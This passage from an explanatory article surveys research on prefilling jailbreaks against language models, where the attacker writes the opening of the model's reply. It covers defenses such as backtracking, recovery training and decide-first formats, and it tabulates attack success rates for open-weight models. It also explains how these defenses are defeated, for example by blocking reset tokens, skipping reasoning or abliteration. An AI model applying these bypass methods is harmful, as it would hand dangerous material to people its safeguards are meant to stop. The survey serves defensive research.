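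Backtracking also helped against repeated attempts. Over ten attempts at each ordinary harmful request, the copy without backtracking gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of requests, compared with 16% for the copy with backtracking. Zhang, Chi and colleagues still say that none of their models was adequately robust.

*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) objected that a full reset can throw away pages of good text because of one bad sentence, and proposed going back only as far as necessary. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) developed this further in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, training a model to state how many tokens to delete. The model learns first from good answers with harmful passages inserted, and then from a second model's scores of its attempts. In tests that put harmful text after a harmless beginning, the attack's success rate against the 8-billion-parameter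 Llama 3 fell from 81% to 3%. The model's scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

The same test included circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts a model's internal activity when harmful output is about to follow. Attacks succeeded against it 18% of the time, and the model produced incoherent text whenever the defense triggered. This doesn't matter when the request is an attack, but it is a poor response to someone who triggered the defense by accident.

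Backtracking relies on the software running the model to delete the harmful text, which is a serious weakness for open-weight models. Zhang, Chi and colleagues assume that an attacker can't block the reset token or change its probability. Someone running the model at home can do both, and can also read the text that should have been deleted. Sel and colleagues tested harmful requests without a prefilled reply and found that blocking the backtracking tokens removed most of the protection from one of their models. The requests succeeded 1% of the time with backtracking and 18% without it, compared with 24% for a model that never had the training. The recovery training of Qi and colleagues is harder to switch off, because the model refuses in ordinary words.

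*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that depends even more on the operator. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and revises all the tokens of a reply together, guided by a second model that scores the result. In a test with 50 requests, prefilling never succeeded against a small Llama 3.2 chat model using this method. But, like a filter, the method protects only people who choose to run the extra program.

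Defenses built into a model's parameters can also work well on one model and badly on another. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a defense designed mainly against attacks in the user's message, and found that it lowered the average success rate of prefilling across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% for three of the models, so it must have averaged at least 46% for the other two.

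### Deciding before replying

All the methods so far try to let a model refuse at any point in its reply. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead accept that the first part of a reply determines the rest, and use that part for an explicit decision. The model writes a line about what the user really wants and what harm could follow, then a line stating whether it will comply or refuse, and then its reply.

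This format makes training simple because the researchers know in advance which practice conversations are harmful, so a program can reward the model for writing the right decision without judging the reply. They built the method for attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. On five collections of such attacks, Llama 3.1 8B's average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. Its rate of needless refusals, measured on XSTest, also rose from 10.0% to 20.4%.

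Ma and colleagues then tested how much protection remains when someone else writes part of the model's output. When they inserted a decision to comply, the trained models still gave safe replies far more often than the untrained ones, so they had evidently learned more than to follow their own decision line. In a second test, the researchers inserted a decision to refuse, followed by the start of a harmful reply. The trained Llama model resisted short openings well, but its resistance gradually weakened as the openings got longer. The trained version of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did only slightly better than the untrained one. The researchers did not set out to defend against people who can write into the reply. That is reasonable for a chat website, but it excludes prefilling attacks on downloaded models.

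Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before a final answer, give an attacker another place to insert text. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) has such a model plan an answer and check it for safety before replying. It reports that prefilling lowered the model's safety score by only 3.68% on average. It also proposes rejecting messages that contain the model's special markers, but only a hosted service can enforce this.

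*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a form of recovery training for reasoning models. Half of the training examples start with misleading reasoning that the model didn't write. For harmful requests, this reasoning leads towards compliance, and for harmless ones, towards a needless refusal. Including the harmless requests is sensible, because a model trained only on harmful openings could learn to apologize after any strange opening. Training on both kinds means the model has to work out which way the opening is wrong.

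### Open-weight models in 2026

Little of this research seems to have reached the models that people download. In February 2026 Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published what they describe as the largest study of prefilling to date, covering 50 open-weight models from six developers. The main test used 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

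The researchers tried 23 kinds of opening with five versions of each, or 115 attempts per request. An approach succeeded on a request if any of its five versions did. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without prefilling. Two automatic judges read the replies without seeing the supplied openings, and the main results count a reply only if both judges found it seriously harmful. These are the shares of requests that succeeded:

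| Model | Five tries, no prefilling | Best single approach | 115 tries, no prefilling | All approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 96% | 83% | 99% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 16% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning skipped | 15% | 91% | 30% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 92% | 9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 87% | 7% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 32% | 1% | 75% |
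| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 93% | 89% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 94% | 80% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23% | 91% | 67% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27% | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 88% | 81% | 97% |

For five of the six models at the top of the table, the best single approach succeeded on 74% to 96% of requests. Meta's models were no more resistant. Llama 4 came out in 2025, after Qi and colleagues and Meta's own researchers had published remedies, but it was about as easy to jailbreak by prefilling as Llama 3.

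The Llama models also gave many harmful answers without prefilling, so the technique added less for them. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which trains defenses on openings modelled on FAR.AI's, measures an attack by the difference

$$P(\text{comply} \mid \text{request, opening}) - P(\text{comply} \mid \text{request})$$

The same subtraction in the first two columns gives 35 percentage points for the smaller Llama 3 and 84 for Kimi-K2-Thinking. By this measure, prefilling weakened Kimi more, because Kimi was more resistant without it.

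The high Llama figures without prefilling deserve some caution. FAR.AI found that the smallest Llama 3.2 chat model gave a harmful answer to 64% of requests within five tries. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.77% for the same model, using a different judge, 520 requests from another collection, and only one try per request. It isn't clear that these differences explain such a large gap. The high rates with prefilling are less surprising because they agree with nearly every earlier test.

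Larger models were not generally safer. Among the Llama 3 chat models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the success rate with all approaches was 97% or 98%. The larger ones refused more often when they wrote the whole reply, but prefilling removed that advantage. In one family of Qwen reasoning models, the larger models were more vulnerable.

The best approach succeeded on 87% of requests with the base version of Llama 3 8B and on 93% with the chat version. The chat version probably did better because it is better at giving useful answers, which the judges required. Still, these figures show no sign that Meta's refusal training helped once someone else had started the reply.

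Some reasoning models resisted better. Qwen3-Next Thinking stands out in the table, although openings tailored to it raised one approach's success rate from 32% to 55%. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mostly rejected harmful text inserted into its reasoning, and all the approaches together succeeded on only 25% of requests. But when the researchers skipped the reasoning stage, the attack succeeded on every request. Other reasoning models often wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. FAR.AI counted these cases as successes, which is right for a model running on the user's own machine, because the user can read everything it writes.

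The figures in the last column apply to an attacker willing to make many attempts. Someone who makes 115 attempts also has to recognize the good answer among them, which may take expertise they lack. The researchers checked some of the judges' verdicts by hand and found a few errors in both directions, too few to change the overall results.

The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, but they expect that most were, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That seems plausible for requests that only need recalled facts, but less so for those that need reasoning. When GPT-OSS skipped its reasoning, most openings lowered its score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points.

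### Security in a model that anyone can change

Critics of open release take results like these as proof that open-weight models are less secure. Meta has argued that openness helps security because a large community finds and fixes flaws quickly.

This research supports the first half of Meta's argument. Outsiders found the weakness, explained it and measured it across dozens of models, and much of that work needed access to the models' parameters. Qi and colleagues had a promising remedy within two months of the Haize Labs demonstration.

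Publishing a remedy doesn't fix anything until a developer trains it into a new model, and the results for Llama 4 suggest that Meta either didn't do this or did it without success. A new release also doesn't replace the copies that people already have. People install security updates for ordinary software because the updates protect them, but an update that makes a model refuse more reliably protects other people from the user. A user with bad intentions therefore has a reason to keep the old version, and Meta cannot recall it. The danger from an old copy is limited to what that model can do, and people who want the best available model will eventually have to move to a newer one.

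Some would object that none of this matters much, because anyone who has the parameters can remove refusal from them directly. FAR.AI's study supports this. It tested versions of three models that others had edited to remove refusals, a procedure known as abliteration. These versions gave harmful answers to between 78% and 98% of requests in five tries, roughly what prefilling achieved with all approaches combined. An automatic judge usually rated the edited versions' answers above the prefilled ones for both Qwen3-Next models, but rated the prefilled answers higher for GPT-OSS. Using abliteration also takes little skill, since people share the edited models online. FAR.AI used one to write most of its openings.

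Resistance to prefilling alone is therefore a small obstacle for a determined person who has downloaded the model. It is more useful where users can't change the parameters. According to Struppek and colleagues, several companies that host models let customers prefill replies, and those customers can't edit or retrain the model. Recovery training would protect these services even if they kept the prefilling feature. It also made Llama 2 more resistant to attacks that don't involve prefilling, which helps any business that runs an open-weight model for the public.

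The objection would also be much weaker if a model could resist both prefilling and editing. *INSEP* (2026) describes one such attempt, a defense against abliteration that includes prefilled replies in its training. At every training step, each harmful request gets an opening drawn at random from a set of 86, and the tests use different openings. But an open-weight model would also have to withstand retraining on harmful examples, which still defeated the recovery training of Qi and colleagues.
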